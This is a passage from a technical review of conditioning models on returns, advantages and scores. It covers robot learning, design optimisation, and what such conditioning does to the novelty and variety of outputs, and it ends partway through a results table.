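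They found that in less predictable environments, a tiny change in the probabilities can cause a sudden jump in performance. A developer therefore can't assume that a policy that works in a simulator with moderate randomness will work almost as well in a slightly different one. They also point out that Schmidhuber foresaw the problem, since he reserved this form of training for predictable environments and suggested using expected returns elsewhere.

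### Separating choices from chance

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea behind ESPER. In its opening example, one action has a 1% chance of earning 100 points and another always earns 10. A policy asked for 100 points always takes the first action and averages 1 point.

The method replaces the return with a code, a short list of numbers that summarises what happened later in the episode. During training, a penalty removes any information about future rewards and states that the agent couldn't have predicted from the history and its latest action. The code can still describe what the agent went on to do. In the example, it could record which action the agent chose but not whether the 1% outcome occurred.

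A user can't easily choose such a code by hand, so the program draws many codes, predicts the average return for each, and gives the policy the code with the highest prediction. Yang and colleagues prove that the predicted return equals the policy's true average return if training is perfect and the data reflect the environment's real probabilities.

On the problem where the recorded agent seldom chose the good action, return conditioning and filtering both picked the two actions equally often, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice and sometimes slips sideways. Dichotomy of Control and Decision Transformer performed about equally well there when 30% of the recorded actions were random. When 70% were random, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, but Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably.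 It also did better on simulated robots with noise added to their movements, especially on the harder tasks.

Yang and colleagues argue that their method avoids two weaknesses of ESPER. ESPER handles random state changes but not random rewards. It also labels each group of episodes by its average return, so two very different behaviours with the same average get the same label, and the policy blends them. Neither method can reliably join the good parts of different episodes, a separate problem known as stitching.

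### Conditioning on advantage

The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than expected. In the gambling task, the random agent averages about −2.17 points. On average, the sure payment yields 3.17 points more than that, the better gamble 0.33 less, and the worse gamble 2.83 less. Only the sure payment has a positive advantage, so a policy asked for a positive advantage always takes it.

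Amin and colleagues draw on a guarantee that a policy's average return can't fall below the reference policy's if it gives more weight to actions that are more likely to be improvements, based on their true advantage. Return conditioning has no such guarantee. In the example where one action always returns 0.9, asking for a return of 1 lowered the average from 0.5 to 0.1.

The guarantee requires the average result of each action, which a single episode doesn't provide. A winning gamble earns 1 point, which is 3.17 above expectation. A developer who calculated advantage from that one result would label the gamble good, and the original problem would return.

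Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence use something in between for their robots. A robot loses 1 point for each step and many more if the episode fails. A value function, trained on all the episodes, predicts the remaining return from the camera images. For a successful episode, this is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of movement is the reward collected during it plus the change in the prediction. If the prediction goes from 200 steps left to 120 over 50 steps, the advantage is −50 + 80 = 30, because the robot did 80 steps' worth of work in 50.

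This limits the effect of luck without removing it. Chance events later in the episode don't affect the label directly, because the value function replaces their actual outcomes with a prediction that averages over many episodes. Chance events within the stretch, such as a shirt happening to fall flat, still affect the label.

The method also identifies which action caused a failure. If the robot picks up an espresso machine's coffee holder at a bad angle, it may fail only later, when it tries to insert the holder. A label for the whole episode would mark every movement as part of a failure, including the good ones. The estimate from a good value function drops when the robot makes the bad grasp.

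The policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When a person takes over to correct the robot, those movements are always labelled positive. In use, the request is always "positive". Guidance could strengthen this request, but Amin and colleagues found that high settings can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements. Adjusting the threshold gave good results more easily.

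### What the robots achieved

Amin and colleagues first tuned the model on demonstrations of each task, then ran one or more rounds of practice and retraining. Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and for a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without interruption. In a stricter test, where the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, the success rate reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

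These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new attempts and, on some tasks, human corrections. To isolate the effect of conditioning, Amin and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and advantage-weighted regression on the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts. Both methods produced far fewer successes per hour than conditioning did. This is good evidence for conditioning, but the comparison covers one task and does not include simple filtering.

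*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) includes filtering as a comparison and reports a much less favourable result for advantage conditioning. On a robotic chess task, plain imitation succeeded 30% of the time, three versions of advantage conditioning 30% to 31%, and filtering 33%. With about twice as much training, imitation reached 32%, the conditioned versions 29% to 32%, and filtering 34%. The differences are small, but filtering beat every conditioned version both times.

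A poor value function is one possible reason. The first one in the chess study memorised its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones, so the researchers replaced it with a smaller model trained for less time. Memorising defeats the purpose of the advantage, because a value function that has memorised an episode's ending, lucky or not, will predict that ending from the start, and its predictions will hardly change when the robot makes a mistake.

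*SimPT* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem. It labels episodes with value models that haven't seen them, and smooths out brief jumps in the models' predictions. A real robot plugging in a network cable succeeded in 24 of 25 trials with the refined labels, compared with 18 of 25 with the standard method. But the chess study also labelled each half of its data with a model that hadn't seen that half, and its results didn't improve.

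Other developers have adapted the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies it to humanoid robots in shops, with "Advantage=True" as the request. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) uses it on a desktop robot and combines it with filtering. The value function learns from both successes and failures, but the policy trains only on successful episodes, where the label marks the better movements.

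Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.7, uses simpler labels. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) label each episode with its length and a quality rating from 1 to 5, and mark the stretches in which the robot made a mistake. When running the model, they can ask for a fast, high-quality performance without mistakes. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), this single model matches the success rates of the separate π\*0.6 models for laundry, espresso and boxes, and is sometimes faster.

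Length and quality describe the whole episode, as a return does, so luck can affect them. This did little harm, probably because folding a shirt is fairly predictable compared with gambling, and because much of the best data came from π\*0.6 robots that had already learned from advantage labels. The result therefore doesn't show that simple labels could have replaced advantage labels from the start.

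### Text and conversation

Luck of this kind hardly matters when a language model writes a single text and a fixed rule scores it. The model picks its tokens at random, but training can make good picks more likely, and nothing outside the model adds randomness before the text is scored. The same is true of a picture rated by a fixed score model, but human raters add some randomness.

A conversation is closer to the gambling task, because the other person's replies are outside the model's control. Suppose a support assistant can either guess the cause of a customer's problem or ask a question first. Guessing solves 30% of cases, all within two messages, while asking first solves 90% but always takes at least four messages. If a developer trains the assistant on conversations labeled by length and outcome, then asks it for a solution within two messages, it will always guess, because its training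 examples of quick success include only correct guesses.

Paster and colleagues tested only games, but they list conversation among the real tasks that involve chance, and the same remedies should in principle apply to it. A developer could label each reply by how much it improved the predicted outcome, averaged over many customers, instead of by how that conversation ended. The assistant's guess would then get a label that reflects its 30% success rate, even in conversations where it happened to be right.

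## Can a model beat the best examples it was trained on?

A model conditioned on a high target score can sometimes beat the best example in its training data by combining features that no single example had together. But the model learns by imitation, so a high target won't necessarily produce a better output, even where luck plays no part in the scores. More dependable progress has come from generating new outputs, scoring them and training again.

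A model can do "better than the data" by beating the average example, which is easy. In the story collection, asking for five stars raised the share of polished stories from 20% to 60%, although readers had seen both kinds before. Beating the best example is harder, because the output has to score higher than anything on record. Hitting a target score absent from the data is a separate test, and the target need not be high. The walking robot of Emmons and colleagues could produce returns of about 70 or 105 but nothing reliable in between. A model can also pass one test and fail another. For example, it beats its data but misses its target if the best recorded design scores 80 and a request for 100 produces one that scores 85.

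### Requests outside the data

Schmidhuber hoped that an agent trained on its own past could obey commands such as "get even more reward within even less time". One version of his algorithm sets the command to twice the highest reward the agent has ever collected. This could work in a simple task. If kicks of strength 1, 2 and 3 sent a ball 10, 20 and 30 metres, an agent told to send it 40 metres could extrapolate to a kick of strength 4.

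As with the request for a six-star story, however, the training examples don't determine the response. One network might output 4, another might stay at 3, and a third might drop back to 1, all with the same training error. The output depends on the network's design and random starting weights, and even the sensible answer is a guess about how balls behave.

In practice, the return a model obtains often levels off as the target rises. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) tested a model trained on recordings of Hopper, the one-legged robot, with a wide range of target returns. The model's return rose with the target up to a point and then stayed about the same, even for targets far outside the data.

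### Good episodes that almost never happen

An achievable target can also be missing from any dataset of realistic size. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with an example in a completely predictable environment. The agent first chooses between two routes. Each right action earns 1 point on the better route and half a point on the worse one, and one wrong action ends the rewards on either route. The agent recorded in the dataset takes each route half the time, but it chooses the right action only a tenth of the time on the better route and half the time on the worse one.

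Most modest returns therefore come from the worse route. Earning 5 points on the better route takes 5 right actions in a row, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The worse route takes 10 in a row, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. A model asked for 5 points will almost always choose the worse route.

Only a return of more than H/2, where H is the number of steps, can't come from the worse route. The recorded agent achieves such a return with a probability of at most

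> 0.5 × 0.1^(H/2)

For an episode of 20 steps, that is about 1 in 20 billion, so a developer would need to record around 20 billion episodes to expect one example. Filtering fails in the same way because it needs the same rare episodes. A method that predicts returns step by step needs only records of the individual actions. Once it has learned that the right action earns a point and leaves the agent in a position to earn another, it can work out the value of a long run of right actions, even if no recorded episode contains one.

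Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a general limit on how much a model loses through imperfect training, compared with a perfectly trained model given the same targets:

> loss in average return ≤ (C/α) × H² × √(2L)

L is the model's average prediction error on the training distribution. C is how much more often the perfectly trained model visits a situation than the recorded agent does, measured at the situation where this excess is largest. α is coverage, which here means the share of episodes that go on to achieve the requested return from the situation where that share is smallest. If α falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, L has to fall by a factor of 10,000 to keep the same guarantee.

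One test of the effect used a dot moving around a flat surface. The data were 100 episodes of a random walk that drifted towards the top right. Each step in a central goal region added 1 point, and each step in a ring around it subtracted 1 point. Since the ring was larger than the goal, a walk that reached the goal had usually lost more points than it gained. Models conditioned on returns never learned to achieve a positive return. They still had difficulty without the ring, but did well when the reward rose gradually as the dot approached the goal, because ordinary episodes then showed which direction was better.

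Return conditioning had an advantage when data was scarce but good. With 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, it beat one of the two return-predicting methods, which was unstable on so little data. Decision Transformer beat both return-predicting methods. With 5,000 expert episodes, the return-predicting methods recovered.

### Joining parts of different episodes

Suppose recorded episodes that start at A sometimes reach a junction, but always take the wrong turn there and earn nothing. Episodes that start at B reach the same junction, take the correct turn, and earn 1 point. The best plan from A is to go to the junction and take the correct turn. The data contain both halves of this plan, but never in the same episode. Joining the halves is called stitching, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an example like this to show that return conditioning can't do it in general,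 even with unlimited data.

The difficulty is that each label describes a whole episode or the rest of one. Every episode from A returned 0, so a request for 1 at A matches nothing in the data. A request for 0 may lead the agent to the junction, but it then takes the wrong turn because its target is still 0. Someone would have to raise the target to 1 at the junction, but the standard program only subtracts rewards from the target. Even raising the target would not help a model that reads the history, such as Decision Transformer, because no episode in the data starts at A and takes the correct turn. By contrast, a method that predicts returns learns that the junction can lead to 1 point and passes this value back to the step that leads there from A.

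To test whether a neural network could still overcome this limit by generalising, Brandfonbrener and colleagues added a wall to the moving-dot task and recorded the two halves of the route to the goal separately. In the easier version, the simple network of Emmons and colleagues did almost as well as the return-predicting methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely. The simple network succeeded only because the usual behaviour from the start already led to the second half of the route. When they added episodes that went the other way from the start, the simple network did no better than filtering.

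Several later methods replace the user's fixed target with one that another network predicts for each situation. At the junction, that network would predict that 1 point is available, so the agent would take the right turn. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, argue that this helps with stitching but not with finding a better action than any in the data for that situation. Their test has one situation, and an action is a number a that earns 1 − a². The best action is 0, which earns 1. The training data contain only actions above 0.5 or below −0.5, so every recorded reward is under 0.75.

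Decision Transformer didn't find the missing actions, and predicting the target didn't solve the problem. The methods that succeeded used a critic, a network that predicts the return of each action. In action gradient, Decision Transformer proposes an action, and the program uses the critic to find a small change that would raise the predicted return. It makes the change, repeats this several times, and uses the action with the highest predicted return. On standard robot and maze datasets, adding this step to an existing method improved the results on all but one. But the one-situation test favours action gradient, because the reward curve is smooth and a small network can continue it correctly across the gap. Where the critic's predictions are wrong, following them would lead to worse actions.

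### Designing materials, molecules and robots

Design problems test more directly whether a model can beat its best example. A developer has records of past designs, such as DNA sequences or robot bodies, each with a measured score, and wants a better one without running new tests during training. The obvious method is to train a model to predict scores and then search for the design with the highest prediction, but this search tends to find designs whose predicted scores are far too high. Conditioning instead uses a model that takes a score and outputs a design. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes this with the same use of Bayes' rule as in the story collection, where the factor p(output) now favours designs that are feasible or close to the data.

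Kumar and Levine (2019) built an early version in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*. To decide how high a score to request, they trained a second model to predict scores from designs. Their program looks for the design with the highest predicted score, considering only designs whose predicted score roughly matches the requested one. If a request for 100 produces a design that the second model rates at 60, the request was probably too high.

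In one test, a higher score meant a younger face. Kumar and Levine trained one model only on photographs of people over 15 and another only on photographs of people over 25, then asked each for the youngest face possible. Thirteen people compared pairs of faces, and the researchers estimated the faces' ages from these comparisons.

| Youngest age in training | Average judged age of outputs | Youngest output |
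|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| 25 | 26.2 | 23.9 |

At best, the first model produced faces about three years younger than the youngest in its training data. The second went only a year younger, and its average output was no younger than the youngest training faces. The comparison is also loose, because it uses real ages for the training photographs but ages judged from appearance for the outputs, and some 15-year-olds look 13.

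Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization*, give clearer measurements. They trained diffusion models on six tasks from the benchmark Design-Bench, giving high-scoring designs more weight, and set the target to the best score in the training data. For each task, the model generated 256 candidates, which the benchmark scored. A score of 1 matches the best design in a larger dataset that the model never saw. The last column shows how much of the gap between the best training score and 1 the best candidate closed.

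| Task | Best training design | Best of 256 candidates | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding, shorter sequences | 0.439 | 0.971 | 95% |
| DNA binding, longer sequences | 0.467 | 0.688 | 41% |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.560 | 27% |
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | 0.565 | 0.957 | 90% |
| Four-legged robot (D'Kitty) | 0.884 | 0.926 | 36% |
| Drug properties | 0.605 | 0.633 | 7% |

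The best candidate beat the best training design on all six tasks, but the test is easier than it looks. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) explains that the standard procedure is to train on only the worst 50% of the known designs for the DNA tasks and the worst 40% for the two robots. About half of the known DNA sequences therefore score higher than the best one in training, and 256 random draws from the full dataset would almost certainly include one of them. None of the six average scores reached 1, the score of the best known design, so the model didn't surpass the best designs already known. The figures also describe the best of 256 candidates after testing, not what a user would get from one request.

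Methods that don't condition on a score also beat the best training design on most of these tasks. Simple gradient search reached 0.981 on the shorter DNA sequences. The conditioned model had the best average rank of the eight methods compared, at 2.8. An evolutionary search had a higher average score, but its results varied enormously between runs.

Krishnamoorthy and colleagues also tested targets above the best score in the data. They sampled points from a mathematical function of two variables, removed the top 10%, and trained a model on the rest. The model proposed points that scored higher than any it had seen, and both its best and its average results peaked when the target was about equal to the best score in the data. Higher targets gave slightly worse results. On a superconductor task, the average score of the outputs followed the target closely up to about the best score in the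 data and less closely beyond it. That task also required guidance, since plain conditioning did very poorly.

These results suggest that a developer should ask the model for the best score on record and let variation in its outputs produce something better. Suppose two changes to a material each add 10 points and no training example has both. A model that has learned the effect of each may sometimes combine them, and the combination will score higher than any training example if the effects add up, though the training data doesn't show whether they do.

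Theoretical results are similar. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) analyses the gap between the target and the average reward of the generated designs. The gap comes from errors in the learned reward and errors in the diffusion model, both within the region where real designs lie and outside it. For targets that the data cover well, the diffusion error within that region grows only in proportion to the target, but it also depends on how far the requested distribution has shifted from the data. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) removes the need for a separately learned reward, but its guarantee still depends on that shift.

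### Why new scores are needed

A model trained only on human examples will probably stay near the level of the best people in the data. Given a high target, it imitates the best of what people did, and it may improve on that somewhat by combining parts of different examples, but it has no way to find out whether a strategy that nobody tried would work. To get better results, a developer can repeatedly score the model's new outputs and train it on those too, as Srivastava and colleagues did.

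In the story example, each round of rating and training increases the share of polished stories. Suppose the model is asked for five stars and writes 1,000 new stories, 600 polished and 400 plain. Readers rate them as before, giving five stars to 360 of the polished stories and 40 of the plain ones. A model trained on these new ratings and asked for five stars again will write polished stories 90% of the time. Another round raises the figure to 98%.

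Without the readers, nothing improves. If the developer simply labels all 1,000 new stories as five-star stories and trains on them, the model learns to write 60% polished stories, as it did already. This holds for any model that trains on its own unselected samples. A training step on an output x changes the model in the direction ∇log p(x), the direction that makes x more likely. Averaged over the model's own outputs, the steps cancel:

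> Σ p(x) × ∇log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇1 = 0

The last step follows because the probabilities always add up to 1. With a limited number of samples, the model will drift a little, but not towards higher scores. The improvement has to come from information outside the model, such as a game's rewards, a laboratory measurement or a reader's opinion. In Luo and colleagues' mathematics experiment, it came from the commenting model, which had seen the correct answers.

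Design programs use the same loop. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) trains its models, generates and filters candidates, tests them, adds the results to the data, and repeats until it has used all its allotted tests. The program also has to propose designs that differ from the known ones. To do this, Kumar and Levine paired known designs with invented scores, higher than any on record, and trained a copy of the model on the mixture. They then tested what the copy proposed and added the real score to the data. On a standard problem whose lowest possible value is −3.322, this method reached −3.315 after 600 tests. Adding noise to the current model's best guess reached only −3.092 after 1,200 tests.

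### Online Decision Transformer

Zheng and colleagues applied the loop to Decision Transformer. After ordinary training on recorded episodes, their agent practises as follows.

1. Fill the replay buffer with the recorded episodes that have the highest returns.
2. Run one episode with a target of twice an expert's return, choosing actions with some randomness.
3. Add the episode to the buffer in place of the oldest one.
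4. Train on episodes from the buffer, labelling each with the return it actually achieved, and go back to step 2.

An agent that always takes its most probable action discovers little, so the training keeps the average randomness of the actions above a set minimum. A version that always chose the same action in the same circumstances became unstable and lost performance during long practice. The agent also soon stopped improving when episodes were not labelled with their actual returns.

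Zheng and colleagues allowed 200,000 steps of practice and compared their agent with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a leading method that predicts returns. The scores are averages over ten training runs, and 100 is expert level. "Medium" data come from an agent about a third as good as an expert, and "replay" data come from the training history of such an agent.

| Task and data | Before practice | After practice | IQL after practice |
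|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.0 | 97.5 | 66.8 |
| Hopper, replay | 86.6 | 88.9 | 96.2 |
| Walker, medium | 72.2 | 76.8 | 80.3 |
| Walker, replay | 68.9 | 76.9 | 70.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.7 | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 40.0 | 40.4 | 44.1 |
| Ant, medium | 91.3 | 90.8 | 100.9 |
| Ant, replay | 86.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 |

Practice added about 50 points in total, compared with about 6 for IQL, which started higher. The two methods finished with similar totals, and more than 60% of the 50-point gain came from one dataset, Hopper medium. In a simple maze with a reward only at the goal, practice raised the success rate from 53% to 89%. These are gains in typical performance, a weaker result than beating the single best recorded episode.

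The agent hardly improved on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. An established method that learned from scratch, without recordings, reached 55.7 in the same number of steps, so better behaviour was evidently possible, but asking the agent for a high return didn't produce it.

Srivastava and colleagues raised their commands as the agent improved. Zheng and colleagues tried something similar by setting the target to a percentile of the returns in the buffer, but found that a fixed high target worked better. A target equal to the expert's return worked about as well as one twice as high, while much higher targets slightly lowered the results and made them more variable.

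Practice also made the agent less controllable. Before practice, its return on Hopper followed the target over a wide range. Afterwards, raising the target stopped making a difference at about an eighth of the earlier level, so most requests produced the same strong performance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agent had settled on nearly a single policy. Its behaviour also becomes harder to predict from the original examples as its own episodes replace them. If a strategy that no person used earns a high return, it enters the data, and later rounds train the agent on it like any other example. Keeping a fixed share of human examples in the buffer could slow this change, though it would probably slow improvement too.

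### When practice stalls

The loop depends on early attempts that come close enough to the target to be informative. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) shows how it can fail after training on poor data. In the paper's example, an action is a number from −1 to 1, and the reward peaks at 1 for the action 0 and falls on both sides. All the actions in the training data lie near the two ends. When asked for a high return, Online Decision Transformer keeps choosing actions that earn little. The program correctly labels these actions as low-return, so the agent learns more about how to earn low returns and never finds the peak.

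The recorded rewards rise slightly from both ends towards the middle, and a method that predicts the return of each action can follow this slope. Return conditioning learns how the action should change when the target changes, but improvement requires learning how the return changes when the action changes. Yan and colleagues found that raising the target slowly didn't solve the problem. Adding a small contribution from a return-predicting method to the usual training did help, especially when the original data had low rewards.

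Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, went further and replaced the imitation objective during practice with GRPO, which makes above-average attempts more likely. They first had to stop relabelling returns. GRPO compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under the policy that produced it. If an agent is told to score 7,200 points and scores 3,000, relabelling changes the command to 3,000, so both probabilities are calculated for a command the agent never received. This makes the comparison unreliable and training unstable.

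Luo and Zhu also restart the simulator from the same point several times, so that GRPO can compare short attempts that differ only in the actions taken. Where restarting isn't possible, a critic can compare the actions instead. The resulting agents outperformed earlier online versions of Decision Transformer on several benchmarks. The agents still receive a target return as input, but during practice the target stays high and the training maximises the score.

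## Can the outputs be both new and good?

A model conditioned on a high score can produce outputs that are both new and good, mainly by combining qualities that appeared separately in its training examples. But the score doesn't measure novelty, and requesting the top score often makes the outputs more alike. A developer who wants original or varied outputs has to ask for them separately, such as with a second score for originality or a command that describes the kind of output.

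### Novelty and variety

Novelty is how far an output is from the training data, and variety is how far a model's outputs are from one another. A high rating guarantees neither. A model that copies a five-star story from its training data gets a high rating with no novelty, and a model that generates the same excellent new story every time has no variety. Novelty and variety don't guarantee quality either, since random letters have plenty of both but no value.

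Different measures of an output's distance from existing texts detect different kinds of similarity. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, compared a language model's poems with about 84,000 public-domain poems and recorded the longest matching run of tokens. In one poem, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, reproduced a run of 68 tokens. A line-by-line paraphrase of a famous poem would look new by this measure. Other measures turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists.

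New outputs come from the network's ability to generalise, not from Bayes' rule itself. If p(output) is an output's share of the training examples, every story outside the collection has a probability of zero, and a model that fitted the collection perfectly could only repeat the five-star stories in it. The network generalises by giving some probability to stories that resemble the ones in its training data. These new stories can be good without exceeding the best score in the data.

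### How a high score narrows the range

To see what happens to variety, divide the story collection into ten equally common types, eight plain and two polished. As before, readers give five stars to 10% of the plain stories and 60% of the polished ones. The effective number of types measures how evenly a model spreads its output over them:

> effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of each type, and the exponent is the entropy. The effective number is 10 for ten equal shares and 1 for a model that writes only one type.

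| Request | Share of each plain type | Share of each polished type | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Five stars | 5% | 30% | 6.8 |
| Five stars, squared weighting | 1.25% | 45% | 3.2 |

When the user asks for five stars, all ten types still appear, but the outputs are only as varied as about seven equally common types would be. Guidance at a strength of 2 approximately squares the weighting. A second round of rating and training also squares it, and a third reduces the variety to the equivalent of 2.2 equally common types. In this example, repeated rating and training improves quality but reduces variety.

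Asking for high scores reduces variety when a few types of output get most of those scores, but it can increase variety when the data contain too much of something that readers dislike. Suppose we count only two types, plain and polished. Their original shares of 80% and 20% give an effective number of 1.65. Asking for five stars changes the shares to 40% and 60%, which gives 1.96. The shares become more even because the more common type gets poor ratings.

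### MIRO's diversity theorem

Dufour and colleagues present a theorem that their image generator, MIRO, preserves the diversity of its training data. The proof assumes a perfectly trained model, which learns the distribution of images at each score level. If a program then requests each level as often as it occurs in the data, the combined outputs have the same distribution as the data, and therefore the same entropy.

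One story in five has five stars, so under this guarantee the program would ask for five stars 20% of the time and for fewer stars 80% of the time. Each plain type makes up 5% of the five-star outputs and 11.25% of the others, so its overall share is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 11.25% = 10%. Each polished type's share is also 10% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%). The mixture has all the variety of the collection, but only because four requests in five are for fewer than five stars. A user who always asks for five stars still gets an effective number of 6.8.

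Another part of the theorem implies that top-scoring images are less varied than bottom-scoring ones, on the assumption that images become more alike as their scores rise. Dufour and colleagues argue that attractive pictures share features such as balanced lighting and coherent colours, whereas a picture can fail through blur, bad composition or the wrong subject. They say users who want more variety can request a lower score. This is an advantage over a filtered model, which has only one setting, but the added variety comes with lower quality. MIRO's default guidance, which contrasts the highest scores with the lowest, would normally make the outputs even less varied.

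Dufour and colleagues also compare conditioning on a score with maximising it, using data that form several clusters and a score that is highest at the centre of the first. A maximiser with a weak KL penalty produces only the first cluster. A conditioned model learns all of them, but it too produces only the first when a user asks for the top score. The two methods therefore hardly differ at that setting, though the conditioned model can still produce the other clusters when asked for lower scores.

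They also claim that maximising with a KL penalty always lowers entropy unless every output has the same score. The two-type count above is a counterexample. A penalised maximiser with a suitable β reaches the same 40% and 60%, and the effective number rises from 1.65 to 1.96. MIRO's own effect on variety has to be measured, and the experiments measured beauty, human preference and accuracy but not how much its pictures for one prompt differ from each other.

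### Conditioning, filtering and maximising

Quark sorts a language model's samples into five groups by score. When asked for the top group, the model wrote much more varied text if it had trained on all five groups than if it had trained on the top group alone.

Several studies report that RLHF reduces the variety of outputs. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite 2024 work by Kirk and colleagues for this finding. Dufour and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by GX-Chen and colleagues that, under common settings, the usual KL penalties by design concentrate outputs on a single high-scoring region.

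A maximiser loses more variety when the penalty is weaker. In the ten-type example, suppose the score is 1 for five stars and 0 otherwise. With β at about 0.28, the best penalised policy has the same shares as conditioning on five stars, so its effective number is also 6.8. With β at 0.1, the number falls to 2.3, and with no penalty it is at most 2. Comparing a conditioned model with a heavily optimised one therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of how strongly the developer optimised the score.

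The same difficulty affects a dispute about text-davinci-002, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022. Proponents of conditioning argue that it preserves variety because it imitates a whole distribution, whereas a maximiser is rewarded for producing only the best outputs. Critics point out that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated samples, yet its answers were strikingly uniform. For example, it strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number. Observers at first blamed RLHF for this behaviour.

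Imitating only highly rated samples is filtering, so text-davinci-002 does not directly test conditioning. It is still relevant because filtering and conditioning aim at the same distribution when the user asks for the top rating. One possible cause of its repetitiveness is that training on a model's own best samples can amount to a step of reinforcement learning. If the samples came from a model already trained this way, the effect would resemble the second round in the story example, where the effective number fell to 3.2. Another possible cause is too many passes over a small set of samples, which could make any fine-tuned model repetitive.

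OpenAI published too few details to settle this. The Quark result suggests that filtering can lose variety that conditioning keeps, so text-davinci-002 is weak evidence against conditioning. The model does show that avoiding reinforcement learning isn't enough to keep outputs varied. A fairer test would use the same rated samples to train one model by filtering, conditioning and reinforcement learning, adjust each version to the same average rating, and count the distinct answers each gives to each prompt.

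### Combining qualities from different examples

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and Creativity* (Franceschelli, 2025) reviews definitions of creativity, including Boden's, which requires a creative product to be new, surprising and valuable. Separate labels seem best suited to producing what Boden calls combinatorial creativity, which means making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas. If a collection has funny stories and stories about grief but no funny stories about grief, a user can still request both from a model that has learned the two labels separately.

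Luo and colleagues base their case for written comments on the possibility that a language model can combine them, much as an image generator can draw a banana on a surfboard. They show mathematically that the best possible model follows Bayes' rule for comments that occur in the training data, but not that a language model can combine comments in this way. For a comment that isn't in the data, the model has to rely on what it already knows about language.

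The comparison with pictures is also imperfect, because a banana and a surfboard can occupy different parts of an image, while correctness and brevity both depend on the whole answer and may conflict. In the earlier mathematics test, asking for a "correct but verbose" answer lowered accuracy by 7 points, which suggests the model hadn't fully separated length from correctness.

MIRO provides some evidence that combining scores can work. Few training images can be in the top group for all seven scores, yet asking for all seven produced pictures that were both attractive and accurate. MIRO's gains on GenEval also came partly from combining objects and colours correctly. Dufour and colleagues tried a more unusual combination, a raccoon in formal clothes with a top hat, a cane and a garbage bag, painted in the style of abstract cubism. They report that MIRO was combining the subject and the style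 successfully by 100,000 training steps, a fifth of the way through training. But GenEval doesn't test whether a combination was absent from a model's training images, so these are only partial tests of novelty.

### Unseen behaviours

Macé, Pierrot and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test in *The Quality-Diversity Transformer* by removing examples from the data. Their model resembles Decision Transformer, but its command describes a behaviour instead of a return. In one task, a four-legged robot has to finish at chosen coordinates on a square 30 units wide. The researchers count a finish as good if it is within 2 units of the target, which is about the width of the robot.

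They first cut the training episodes to 50%, 30% or 10% of the original density. The model still reached its targets with reasonable accuracy, even though many exact positions were missing. Then they removed whole zones, either in a pattern of tiles or across the upper part of the square. The model was much worse at reaching these zones. The tile pattern probably removed only certain pairs of coordinates, leaving each horizontal and each vertical coordinate somewhere in the data. If so, training on both coordinates separately wasn't enough for the model to combine them reliably.

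Positions should also be easier to interpolate between than most qualities of a story, because nearby targets require similar movements. A writer can't usually get halfway between a comedy and a tragedy by slightly adjusting each sentence. The experiment suggests that requests falling between well-covered examples can succeed, but it gives less reason to expect success when a whole region has no examples.

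The model's command doesn't ask for quality, which comes from the choice of training data. Macé and colleagues build on MAP-Elites, a search method that divides the possible behaviours into cells and tries to find a good policy for each:

1. Start with random policies, test them, and store each one in the cell that matches its behaviour.
2. Pick some stored policies, alter copies of them at random, and test the copies.
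3. Store a copy if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the policy already there.
4. Return to step 2.

In the second task, a two-legged robot runs forward, and its score is its speed minus a penalty for energy use. The cells divide behaviours by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. The search therefore keeps a good runner for each style of running, even if another style is faster. A user gets variety by changing the command, and quality because the search has already selected good runners.

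Luck is a problem here too, because ordinary MAP-Elites tests each policy once and so tends to keep policies that did well by chance from one starting position. Macé and colleagues test each policy ten times and replace a stored policy only if the new one has a higher average score and behaves more consistently. They then choose the most reliable policy for each of 100 zones (50 for the runner) and train the transformer on 300,000 episodes from these policies. The table shows the average distance between the requested and the actual behaviour, so lower is better. The runner's behaviour has two values between 0 and 1.

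| Method | Four-legged robot | Runner |
|---|---|---|
| Closest policy from ordinary MAP-Elites | 6.38 | 0.163 |
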